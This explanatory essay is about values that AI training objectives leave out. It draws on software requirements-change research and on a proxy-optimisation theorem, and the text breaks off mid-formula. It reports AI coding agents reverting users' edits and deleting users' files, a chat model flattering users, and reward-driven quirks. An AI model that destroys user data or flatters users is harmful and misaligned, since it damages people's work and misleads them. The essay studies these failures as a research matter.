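# Handling values that no training objective anticipated once an AI system is deployed

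## How a value comes to be missing from an AI system's objectives

Developers train an AI system to do well on what they can measure, but its users judge it on much more. In November 2025, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* that its Codex models, which write and edit software, were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered the user's edits. According to the *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), OpenAI had trained the first of these models to write code in a human style, follow instructions precisely and run tests until they passed, none of which concerns leaving other people's work alone.

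An objective is a measurable criterion that training pushes a system to satisfy, such as a helpfulness score. A value dimension is one respect in which people judge the system's behaviour, whether or not anyone measures it. An omitted value is a value dimension that people care about but that no training objective represents. A system with an omitted value has learned from a proxy objective, an incomplete stand-in for everything its designers and users want. Software projects have had a similar problem for decades, because customers keep discovering needs that nobody put in the specification.

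### Training on several objectives

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes three stages of training a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of books, websites and other text. The resulting model can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning then trains it on example instructions paired with good responses. In the last stage, alignment, developers adjust the model using judgements about which responses are better. Objectives such as helpfulness and safety are mostly introduced at this stage.

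Those judgements usually take the form of preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, either overall or on a named objective. People can't label every response a model will produce during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on the labels to give each response a numerical score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that scored well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. The labels still determine what counts as better, so DPO doesn't protect a value that the labels leave out.

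*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, gives unusually full figures. For helpfulness, DeepSeek assembled 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of its models judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear margin. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Simple rules did the rest of the scoring by checking whether the final answer to a maths problem matched the reference answer, whether code passed its test cases, and whether the reasoning was inside the right tags.

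To train on all of this at once, developers usually add the scores up:

r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn

Each r on the right is the score on one objective, and each weight w sets how much a point on that objective is worth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical version for a chat model, with one component each for helpfulness, safety and format. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how models increasingly learn from several automatically checkable rewards at once, some as narrow as a single constraint in a complicated instruction.

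Even when the list of objectives is complete, maximising a weighted sum can miss good compromises between them. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out that some of these compromises never get the highest total, whatever the weights. Suppose one behaviour scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 1, and a balanced one scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced behaviour always totals 0.4, while at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more. Developers can avoid this problem by maximising helpfulness only among responses above some safety threshold, but they still need a safety score to apply the threshold to.

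### No component, or too little weight

A value is omitted when no component in the sum represents it. This differs from giving a component too little weight, although the two faults can look the same to a user.

A developer can include the right values in an objective but weight them wrongly. For example, one response to a risky medical question might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while another scores 0.6 and 1.0. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, the totals are 0.83 and 0.64, so training favours the unsafe response. With both weights at 0.5, the totals are 0.55 and 0.80, so training favours the safer one.

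Two coding runs can both score 0.8 for correctness and 0.9 for format even though one of them deleted the user's edits. Their total scores are then equal whatever weights correctness and format are given. If the destructive run scores slightly higher on correctness, perhaps because reverting an awkward edit made the tests pass, training favours it as long as correctness has any positive weight.

Mathematically, an omitted value can be treated as a component with a weight of zero. In practice, though, a component with a low weight already has a definition, data, a scorer and a curve that engineers can watch fall during training. For an omitted value, engineers would have to build all of these before there was any weight to raise.

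In real cases, an objective that is present may work against a value that is weak or absent. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that asks the user clarifying questions before it answers a possibly dangerous request. Its developers first borrowed a reward from earlier question-asking systems, but the efficiency component of that reward favours fewer questions, so it discouraged clarification where the risk was. Their own reward has four components, for safety, helpfulness, needless refusal and efficiency. The safety weight dominates, and the efficiency weight is small.

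The line between included and missing values is also less clear when part of the objective is a learned judgement. Labels for "better overall" can reflect qualities that nobody listed, such as politeness or a sensible length, so a broad reward model may weakly represent a value that nobody intended it to include.

### Four ways a value goes missing

Sometimes a value is missing because nobody thought of it. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored creature metaphors highly. People want a model that doesn't keep repeating the same figure of speech, but it is hard to imagine anyone listing that as an objective beforehand.

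A developer can also document a value without making it a training objective. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had a section on emotional reliance, and Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* quotes its observation that some early users' language "might indicate forming connections with the model." Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, along with training to address it. Automated graders rated the previous GPT-5 compliant 50% of the time and the retrained version 97% of the time on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations. The announcement does not specify whether earlier training had addressed the problem, so the missing training signal is an inference from the late test and the low starting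 score.

The same gap shows up on a larger scale. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a written account of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an attempt to make intended behaviour explicit to the public as well as inside training. When OpenAI tested models against the whole document, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and two later models 84% and 87%.

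A missing value is harder to foresee when another part of training had been protecting it by accident. DeepSeek built R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by skipping the usual fine-tuning on example responses and going straight to reinforcement learning with two equally weighted rewards, for accuracy and format. The model got much better at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Neither reward covered readability, and the skipped examples would ordinarily have taught it. This last point is an inference, though DeepSeek's remedy fits it. For R1, the company brought back several thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward based on the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the new reward slightly lowered performance, and that DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can follow. OpenAI's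 April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users, seemingly for a similar reason.

Other values hardly matter until people use the system in a new way. When Codex launched in May 2025, each agent worked in its own isolated container in the cloud and the user reviewed the changes before accepting them, so a deleted file was a nuisance at most. By November, people were also running Codex on their own computers, where the files were the only copies they had. OpenAI's May document had listed accidental data destruction as a possible harm if Codex ever ran on a user's machine. But the protection it listed was the container, not training, so this is partly a case of a value that OpenAI wrote down but didn't train Codex to follow.

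To correct this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. On a new test of avoiding destructive actions, OpenAI scored GPT-5-Codex at 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex at 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 0.75. OpenAI describes the new reward only for the last model, so the rise from 0.66 to 0.70, nearly half of the total improvement, probably came from something else.

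The reward also did not cover everything people mean by "don't destroy my work". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company trained its newer models to avoid overwriting users' changes, even without the cautionary prompts that earlier models had needed. It also reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. That same month, a handful of users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said this happened mostly when people ran Codex with full access and no sandbox, and the model deleted the user's home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary directory.

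### The same problem in software

In software engineering, a requirement is a stated condition that a system must meet for its stakeholders, such as "a patient can cancel an appointment up to 24 hours ahead". Stakeholders are the people who use the system, pay for it, build it or are affected by it. For a clinic's booking program, the stakeholders are patients, receptionists, the clinic's owner and the programmers, including patients who never go online and find every slot taken. Engineers gather the requirements into a specification, write code to meet them and write tests to check the code.

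Traceability means keeping records that link each requirement back to its origin, such as a receptionist's request or a law, and forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. When someone complains about how the software handles cancellations, a programmer can follow the links to the few files involved.

Suppose the clinic learns six months after release that blind patients can't use the calendar. They had always needed to use it, but nobody had stated that need, so nobody wrote code or a test for it, and the program passed all its tests. This is a late-emerging requirement, which people recognise only after agreeing the specification, and often only after release. Such requirements are common enough that researchers have measured how often they occur.

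A value missing from an AI system's objectives closely resembles a requirement missing from a software specification. Software tests are based on the specification, and reward scores are based on the list of objectives, so a perfect result on either is no evidence that nothing was left out. Having several stakeholders complicates both, and Vamplew and colleagues note that any decision affecting several stakeholders involves several objectives. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which is roughly how experienced software teams treat requirements.

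### Where a trained model differs from a program

Three differences limit how far lessons from software carry over.

A trained model has no separate line of code for each value. The clinic's programmers can open the file that handles cancellations, but a model's tendency to be honest or careful is spread across a vast number of numerical parameters that also affect its other behaviour. McKinlay and colleagues note that this opacity makes it hard to determine what influence a value has in a system. Developers can still sometimes trace a behaviour to its training inputs. In the goblin case, OpenAI compared outputs with and without the creature words for the same tasks, and found that the Nerdy reward favoured the creature versions in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. This comparison identified the reward responsible, but not a place inside the model to edit.

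Retraining a model to change one behaviour can change others too. In an ordinary program, boundaries between modules usually limit the damage from a careless edit. Chen and colleagues write that new training disturbs internal features that already encode the model's earlier behaviour, which can make the model forget how to do something it used to do well. Behaviour can also spread to contexts where it wasn't rewarded. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. The side effects aren't always bad or large. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the October 2025 update raised the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976, with small gains in most other safety categories and a slight drop on extremism, from 0.933 to 0.925.

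A model may also have already learned an unlisted value from its general training text. A booking program with no code for blind patients does nothing for them, but a language model has read an enormous amount of human writing about courtesy, honesty and other people's property, so it may behave tolerably on a value that no objective mentions. How well it behaves varies a lot. Before OpenAI trained codex-1 to admit when it could not complete a task, the model did so in 15% of test cases, while GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 on sparing users' edits without any reward for it that OpenAI has described. These figures come from different tests, and both models had plenty of other training, so neither figure isolates the effect of the general text. That effect is easier to see in R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning on example responses, and there it was unhelpful. DeepSeek attributes the model's mixing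 of languages to the several languages in the underlying model's training text.

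## What software projects show about needs that emerge late

Software teams often record every change they make to an agreed specification. Researchers have used these records to work out how much requirements change, where the changes come from and what they cost. AI developers have published little such data about their training objectives, so the software figures are the closest available substitute for a forecast of how those objectives will change.

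### How much requirements change

The usual measure of how much a project's requirements change is requirements volatility. *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell, 2004) defines it as the number of requirements added, deleted and modified in a period, divided by the total number of requirements.

Suppose the specification for the clinic's booking program has 40 requirements. In March the team adds three, deletes one and rewords four:

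volatility = (3 + 1 + 4) / 40 = 20%

The program now has 42 requirements. In April the team rewords the same four again, which gives 4/42, or about 10%. The two months add up to about 30%, but the team has changed or removed only five of the original 40 requirements (12.5%). A high rate can therefore come from a few requirements that the team keeps rewriting. The measure also ignores the size of each change, so changing the cancellation limit from 24 hours to 12 counts as much as making the whole calendar usable for blind patients.

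People often quote volatility figures without these distinctions. Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues (2008), in *Requirements Change*, write that on average 20% to 53% of the original requirements change by the time a project ends. They credit the lower figure to Capers Jones, who ran a software consultancy, and the upper one to the Standish Group, a research firm, but neither figure has a firm basis.

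The Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995) draws on a survey of 365 IT executives about 8,380 applications. It reports that 52.7% of projects finished late, over budget and with fewer features than specified, which is probably where the 53% comes from, but it has no figure for the share of requirements that changed. Those projects delivered 61% of their specified features on average. This figure reflects how much the teams dropped and doesn't show how many new needs they discovered.

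For the 20%, Davis and colleagues cite Jones (1996), *Strategies for managing requirements creep*. The abstract of that article explains why requirements change but gives no percentage. In a column for *IEEE Software* in March of the same year, Jones put the average rate of change at about 1% per calendar month, which would reach 20% after 20 months. But he applies this rate to growth in the product, not to the share of original requirements that changed. On a 12-month project, more than 10% of the finished product would not have been defined in the requirements phase, and on a 36-month project, almost a third. Jones doesn't explain in the column how he chose or measured the projects. In *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering*, Jones (2011) later gave a rate of more than 2% a month. O'Reilly's *Mid-Project*, an extract from *Rapid Development*, gives about 25% for a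 typical project, but it too relies on older books.

Studies of single projects are narrower, but their counts are more careful. Nurmuliani and colleagues examined one release of a commercial product with about eight million lines of code and 120 developers. Over 16 months, staff filed 78 change requests, 42 of them about requirements. Requirements volatility peaked at 16.85% in May 2002, when reviewers were finishing the specification, and fell to zero by November. The researchers call the overall rate of 6% tolerable. That rate seems to be an average of the monthly rates, which add up to about 41%, so the apparent gap between 6% and 20% may be misleading.

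An IT supplier with offices in England and Ireland recorded much more change on a government project that also took 16 months and ended in August 2010. Over the whole project, the team logged 282 requirements changes and finished with 240 requirements, a volatility of about 118%. Of those 240 requirements, 200 (83%) changed at least once.

For projects lasting a year or more, the figures range from about a tenth of the requirements to more than four-fifths, partly because people counted different things. It seems safe to expect an agreed specification to turn out incomplete, but not by any particular percentage. These figures also mostly describe change before release, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many needs will emerge once people are using the product.

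### Where the changes come from

There is little evidence on what causes requirements to change. *Causes of requirement change* (2012), a systematic review, screened many papers and found only five that reported empirical evidence, covering six studies.

Nurmuliani and colleagues worked out what caused the change requests by reading the request forms, checking them against other project documents and interviewing managers. The three main causes were changes in what customers and the market wanted, developers' growing understanding of the product, and the company's goals and policies. Of the 42 requests about requirements, 37 involved a single type of change: 21 were additions, eight were deletions and eight were modifications, mostly rewording.

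Of the 21 additions, eight improved the design, six enhanced the product's functions, three followed from product strategy and two fixed defects from earlier releases. Only two were labelled "missing requirements", which meant that the team had failed to capture them at the start or had discovered them during detailed design. This probably understates how much the team had missed. If a developer noticed a gap during a design review, the team could easily label the change "design improvement", and the researchers found that the forms recorded little about why people wanted a change.

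Jones's 1996 article explains more fully why requirements change as understanding grows. Many programs automate work that people only partly understand, and automating it exposes cases that nobody had defined. A receptionist may have used her judgement for years to fit in urgent patients, but a programmer automating her work has to ask what the rule is. Jones concludes that creeping requirements are troublesome but "often a technical necessity".

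More recent interviews support the same conclusion. *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design* (Aaramaa, Dasanayake and colleagues, 2017) reports on interviews held in late 2014 with 15 people who designed software at one company. It identifies changing customer needs, evolving technical understanding and frequently shifting priorities as sources of volatility.

The government project provides the most detailed data on the cost of each kind of change. Before it began, researchers asked experienced project managers to group 73 known causes of change, and the managers settled on five sources. As each change arose, the team recorded its source, its cost, and how it was discovered.

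| Source of change | What it might mean at the clinic | How changes most often came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Rival clinics start offering video appointments | Only one such change occurred |
| Organisation | The clinic merges with another practice | Events outside the project (59%) |
| Project vision | The owner decides that the program should also handle prescriptions | Demonstrations and reviews (50%) |
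| Specification | Receptionists explain that some appointments need two rooms | Testing (63%) |
| Solution | The chosen calendar software can't handle repeat bookings | Turning one piece of work into the next, such as a design into code (100%) |

The changes took 2,405.5 days of work, more than half of the project's total of 4,222. The researchers compared 269 of them, leaving out the single market change and 12 deletions that required no work. Organisational changes had the highest median effort, followed by changes to the vision, the specification and the solution, although the difference between organisation and vision was not statistically significant. Specification changes took less work individually but were so common that they accounted for 46% of the total effort spent on changes.

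Changes also took more work when more stakeholder groups had to agree to them. The median change took 2 days of work with one group, 4 days with two and 10 days with three or more. The negotiation itself may not have caused the extra work, because large changes tend to involve more people.

About 70% of the spending went on what the customer and supplier classed as opportunities to improve the product, and most of the rest went on correcting defects. This classification helped determine the customer's bill, so both sides had money at stake. They sometimes disagreed about it, particularly when the customer had expected something that the documents never stated. An omitted value usually leads to the same kind of disagreement, because the user feels that the product is broken while the developer can point to a specification that it satisfies.

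The project manager also judged how easily the team could have found each change sooner, and rated earlier discovery almost impossible for 26% of the organisational changes, compared with 2% to 4% of the changes from the other sources. With better analysis, the team might therefore have caught many of the specification changes, but it couldn't have predicted a decision the customer hadn't yet made. These are one manager's judgements about one project, which followed a strict sequence of specifying, building and testing. A team that showed users early versions might have found the vision changes sooner.

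In the same study, requirements that depended on more of the others changed more, with a rank correlation of 0.59 between dependency and total volatility. Business complexity had no detectable relationship with volatility, and technically complex requirements changed slightly less than simple ones, perhaps because people had thought harder about them.

### What seven spacecraft needed after launch

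Anomaly reports from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds and flies spacecraft for NASA, are good evidence about needs that appear in operation. Operators file a report when a spacecraft behaves in a way they don't expect, even if the software followed its specification exactly. The reports can therefore reveal missing requirements as well as broken code.

Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, analysed 189 of these reports, all from the most critical category. The reports came from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999, including the Jupiter mission Galileo, the Saturn mission Cassini, and two that NASA lost at Mars. Lutz and Mikulski left out the software updates that teams plan for each mission phase, so every change they counted was a response to an unexpected problem.

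Of the 189 reports, 44 concerned the flight software, the programs running on the spacecraft. Fifteen led to corrections in the code alone and nine to corrections in the design. Two dealt with faulty earlier patches, one led operators to send an emergency command that already existed, and one proposed a fix that the team rejected because of its cost and schedule. Five had too little information to classify. The remaining 11 led to new requirements.

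Seven of those 11 requirements dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, drifting debris interfered with the equipment that determined its position, so the team required the software to tolerate a temporary loss of vision. On another, two units meant to back each other up both failed, and messages piled up until they overflowed their queue.

The other four requirements made the software compensate for hardware problems, because engineers could change the software but couldn't replace hardware in space. A damaged solar panel couldn't deploy as planned, so the software needed a new capability. Noise from an antenna was corrupting sensor readings and causing needless resets, so the software had to account for the noise.

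None of the 11 changes corrected a mistaken requirement. This surprised Lutz and Mikulski, who suggest that testing before launch had already removed most of the mistakes in the requirements. An earlier study by Lutz is consistent with this, since most of the critical problems found during testing on two similar spacecraft involved requirements or interfaces. But the sample is small. Even if a fifth of all such changes corrected mistaken requirements, a sample of 11 would include none of them about 9% of the time.

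The other 145 reports led to changes in things such as operating procedures, ground software and documents. Lutz and Mikulski checked whether any of these changes had made up for gaps in the flight software's requirements. They found only six reports of a flight software problem that the team had handled in some other way, and judged that none of the six would have changed the flight software's requirements.

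In their follow-up article, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) count seven critical reports in which the team discovered a new requirement and met it with an operating procedure. In one case, operators had to make sure that only one stream of data was transferring at a time. If these seven are treated as missing requirements, the total rises from 11 to 18, or about 10% of the critical reports. A procedure avoids changes to complicated software on which the mission depends, but people have to follow it every time, and several of the reports described occasions when they hadn't.

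The follow-up also covers testing on the two Mars Exploration Rovers. Of 218 test reports aimed at flight software, 46 (21%) involved missing or incomplete requirements, compared with 11 of 44 (25%) in flight. The samples aren't strictly comparable, because the flight reports were all critical, while the test reports covered every severity. But heavy testing clearly hadn't found every missing requirement. The gaps found in testing mostly involved subtle interactions between components, while those found in flight involved rare situations and ageing hardware.

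Lutz and Mikulski recommend studying possible failures thoroughly before launch, but find it "difficult to see" how better requirements work could rule out changes like these. Their spacecraft also presented an easier case than most products do in one respect, because a small group of trained operators used each one and broadly agreed about what the mission was for. A product with millions of users will meet more unusual situations, and its users will disagree about what they want from it.

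### Whether delay makes a fix more expensive

Many software engineers believe that a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix late than early. The usual explanation is that changing one sentence in a specification can force changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions. A chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* made the idea famous, and people have quoted cost increases of 100 times or more ever since.

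Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind this belief and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. They cite, for example, a table of nine supposed studies of the effect, of which only Boehm's used data from real projects. Still, practitioners in their small survey agreed with the belief more strongly than with any of the ten other "laws" of software engineering listed.

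They then tested it on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time to the minute and record every defect, including when it was introduced and removed. To estimate the time needed to fix a defect, the researchers divided the time spent on a task by the number of defects fixed during it. For example, if three people spent 30 minutes in a review and fixed nine defects, the review took 90 minutes of work, or 10 minutes per defect.

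The figures for defects that began in the requirements phase are the most relevant here. The last column gives the time within which the team had fixed 90% of the defects.

| Where the team fixed the defect | Median minutes | 90th percentile, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Test of a single unit | 10 | 40 |
| Test of the units together | 33 | 95 |
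| Test of the whole system | 24 | 126 |

Each defect took two or three times as long to fix in the later tests, but the table shows nothing close to a hundredfold increase. Menzies and colleagues counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter, and none in this table met both criteria. The only difference that did, across all the phases they compared, was for defects from the planning phase, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

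This is good evidence against a universal law that fix times rise steeply with delay, but weaker evidence that delay has no effect, because fix times varied so much that the test could easily miss a doubling. For example, the middle half of the fix times for requirements defects found in system testing spanned 108 minutes.

The records also stop before delivery, so the sample leaves out the fixes that matter most here, those to products that customers were already using. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported huge increases even before delivery. That is a fair criticism of those studies, but it doesn't measure what happens after delivery, when customers have data in the system and habits built around it. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM had reported that fixes after delivery on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, although nobody can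 check the underlying data.

The projects were also mostly small and short, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. They all used a process designed to catch problems early. The researchers didn't separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. The researchers leave open whether the effect persists in very large systems, in software where failure is dangerous and in poorly run projects. Fixing a defect also means correcting something the team had already made, which may be a smaller job than meeting a need that nobody had considered.

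On the government project, late changes did look expensive. User acceptance testing, the last phase, accounted for 38% of all spending on changes, and the median cost of vision and specification changes rose sharply in that phase. The researchers couldn't tell whether the late changes were bigger or whether they cost more because the team had to redo finished work.

Software projects whose requirements change more tend to run late and over budget. Zowghi and Nurmuliani (2002), in *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance*, surveyed Australian software companies and received usable answers about 52 projects. Requirements volatility correlated at −0.41 with finishing on time and −0.31 with finishing within budget. These correlations are moderate and based on managers' memories. Poor management could also cause both the changes and the overruns, so freezing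 the requirements wouldn't necessarily have prevented the overruns.

### The cost of refusing to change

Davis and colleagues argue that freezing the requirements can do more harm than changing them. Their argument depends on a distinction between a need, which is what people want from a product, and a requirement, which is what the team has written down. Users' needs will keep changing even after a team freezes its requirements.

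They express the argument as a comparison between two costs. The cost of developing a system depends on the original requirements, R, and the changes to them, ΔR. The cost of satisfying customers, C_S, also depends on how far the requirements are from the needs, N:

C_S ~ R, ΔR, δ(R, N), δ(ΔR, ΔN)

The symbol ~ means that the cost grows with everything on the right, and δ is the mismatch between the two things in brackets. A team that refuses all changes reduces ΔR to zero, but if needs are changing, the last mismatch grows. The clinic's booking program might be finished on time and within budget, with few recorded defects, and still be useless to patients who now expect to book by phone app.

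The formula doesn't show how much change is right. Davis and colleagues offer no data, and the graphs in their paper have no scales. They do establish that a low rate of change can't count as success by itself, because it can occur either when a team understood its users perfectly or when it stopped listening to them.

They don't recommend accepting every request, either. They say that changing the requirements when needs haven't changed is also harmful, because the team does extra work and moves further from what people want. Jones also warns that clients sometimes ask for "toxic" requirements, whose dangers they don't recognise. The clinic's owner, for instance, might not think about privacy when asking to let receptionists see every patient's full medical history. So a developer who hears about a missing value still has to decide whether it belongs in the product.

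Timing also affects the balance. Zowghi and Nurmuliani consider changes constructive when they come before the team agrees on the specification, because people are still working out what they want. They call later changes only "possibly destructive". Davis and colleagues would answer that a late change is still worth making if the need behind it is real and important enough.

### What carries over to trained models

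The causes of late change in software projects should apply well to AI systems, because they come from people and circumstances and have little to do with code. The cases already described fit these causes closely. Codex moved onto users' own computers, DeepSeek learned by building R1-Zero that the model's reasoning was hard to read, and OpenAI made a policy decision to add emotional reliance to its safety tests. A general-purpose chat model also serves far more kinds of people than a booking program does, so its developers should probably expect more unanticipated needs.

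The volatility percentages can't be applied to a trained model, because calculating them requires counting requirements and a model has no comparable list. A single helpfulness score may cover hundreds of things that a software team would write down separately. Developers could count the statements in a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but that would measure changes to the document, and a model doesn't automatically follow a new sentence in it.

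The number of values missing from a model's objectives is also a poor guide to the number of failures its users will see, because the model may have picked up unlisted values from its general training text. Developers can also underestimate the problem, since a model that behaves well in ordinary situations may give them no reason to suspect that training never covered a value.

The spacecraft results suggest that such gaps will tend to appear in unusual combinations of circumstances. That matches OpenAI's explanation of how GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Mission teams also fixed many problems outside the flight software. AI developers can do something similar by limiting what a model can access, as OpenAI did with Codex's original containers.

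Some late corrections to a model, though, require changing or removing an existing reward. Lutz and Mikulski think that testing had removed the incorrect requirements before launch, but AI developers can't count on their tests to remove faulty rewards. The goblin habit, for example, came from a reward that was already there. Adding another objective alongside such a reward might leave the cause in place.

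The findings on whether late fixes take longer apply least to AI systems. Menzies and colleagues measured the time it took to find a fault, change something and check the result. Retraining a model can disturb its other behaviour, so developers have to recheck much more than the part they meant to change. Late fixes were traditionally thought to be harder because one small change spreads through the whole system, which may describe a trained model better than it describes modern software. The finding that requirements with many dependencies change most hints at the same difficulty, since all of a model's values share the same parameters.

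Even so, a late correction doesn't always do much harm. When OpenAI retrained GPT-5 on emotional reliance, for instance, this did little harm to its other safety scores. Retraining can do more damage in other cases, and this changes the balance that Davis and colleagues describe. Leaving a real need unmet still harms a model's users, but adding the missing value may weaken others they rely on.

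## What optimisation does to a value left out, and what limits the damage

If an AI system's objectives leave out a value, the system can serve that value steadily worse as training goes on, because training pushes up whatever the objectives measure and may do so by reducing everything else. By contrast, if a team leaves blind patients out of the specification for a clinic's booking program, the calendar is useless to them at release but no worse a year later. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out mathematically when optimisation must harm an omitted value and what would prevent it.

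### A model of an incomplete objective

Their model describes the world by L attributes that people care about, s = (s1, ..., sL). Utility, U(s), is how good people find the state, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. The designers give the system a proxy objective, P, which depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those J.

Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and raising any attribute increases C. Each attribute i also has a floor, b_i, below which it can't fall. The system changes the state gradually and, by assumption, eventually reaches the highest possible value of P.

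Theorem 1 covers the case where the state settles down at some final point s*. In that case, every attribute k missing from the proxy ends at its floor:

s*_k = b_k

Suppose that in s*, the state the system ends in, an unmentioned attribute k is above its floor. The system could then lower k by a small amount ε and use the resources this frees to raise some proxy attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state would be possible and would have a higher P, because P ignores k and rises with j. So s* would not be the state with the highest P, which contradicts the assumption that the system maximises P.

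Gains on the proxy attributes might still make up for these losses. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which they can't, which is that the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every number u. This condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy of this kind and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that, if b_k < B, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower. Since u can be any number, the loss then has no limit, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

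Compact means, roughly, that all the states that are both possible and good enough fit inside a finite box. If the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. For an example that fails this condition, suppose two attributes have utility A + B and the limit is A + B ≤ 10. A state with A at 1,000 and B at −990 is possible and has a utility of 10, the highest the limit allows. The system can keep trading B for A forever without making anyone worse off. Most things people value can't be traded this way. The tenth hour of entertainment in a day is worth less than the first, and doesn't make up for a lost night's sleep. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns of this kind, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to make the set compact.

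The theorem applies to every choice of J attributes, so picking better ones doesn't help if the system optimises them without end. Even a complete list might not be enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which a small mistaken reward for a step towards the goal leads the system to stay at that step and never reach the goal.

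### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers choose A + B as the proxy.

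The paper gives no starting values, so suppose for illustration that the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue, and that no attribute can fall below 0. The table shows one path optimisation could take.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
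| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility at first, because revenue and engagement start low and the system can raise them with little sacrifice. After (5, 5, 5, 5), the proxy rises by another 4.1 points while utility falls by 5.9, and nearly 2 points of that fall come with the proxy's last 0.14-point gain. Engineers who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

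The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The example shows the turning point and the fall to the minimum, but not the unlimited loss of Theorem 2.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing the attributes that the proxy leaves out. If C and D stay at 6, they use up 72 of the 100 units, and the system does best by raising A and B to 3.74 each with the remaining 28. Utility ends at about 19.5. Every gain in the proxy is now a real gain, because it can't come at the expense of C or D. But the system also can't make the trades that would raise utility to 20. Somebody also has to tell it what to leave alone, which is hard when the omitted attributes are, in the paper's words, "a presumably large and unknown set".

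The second remedy lets people replace the proxy as the situation changes. It relies on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

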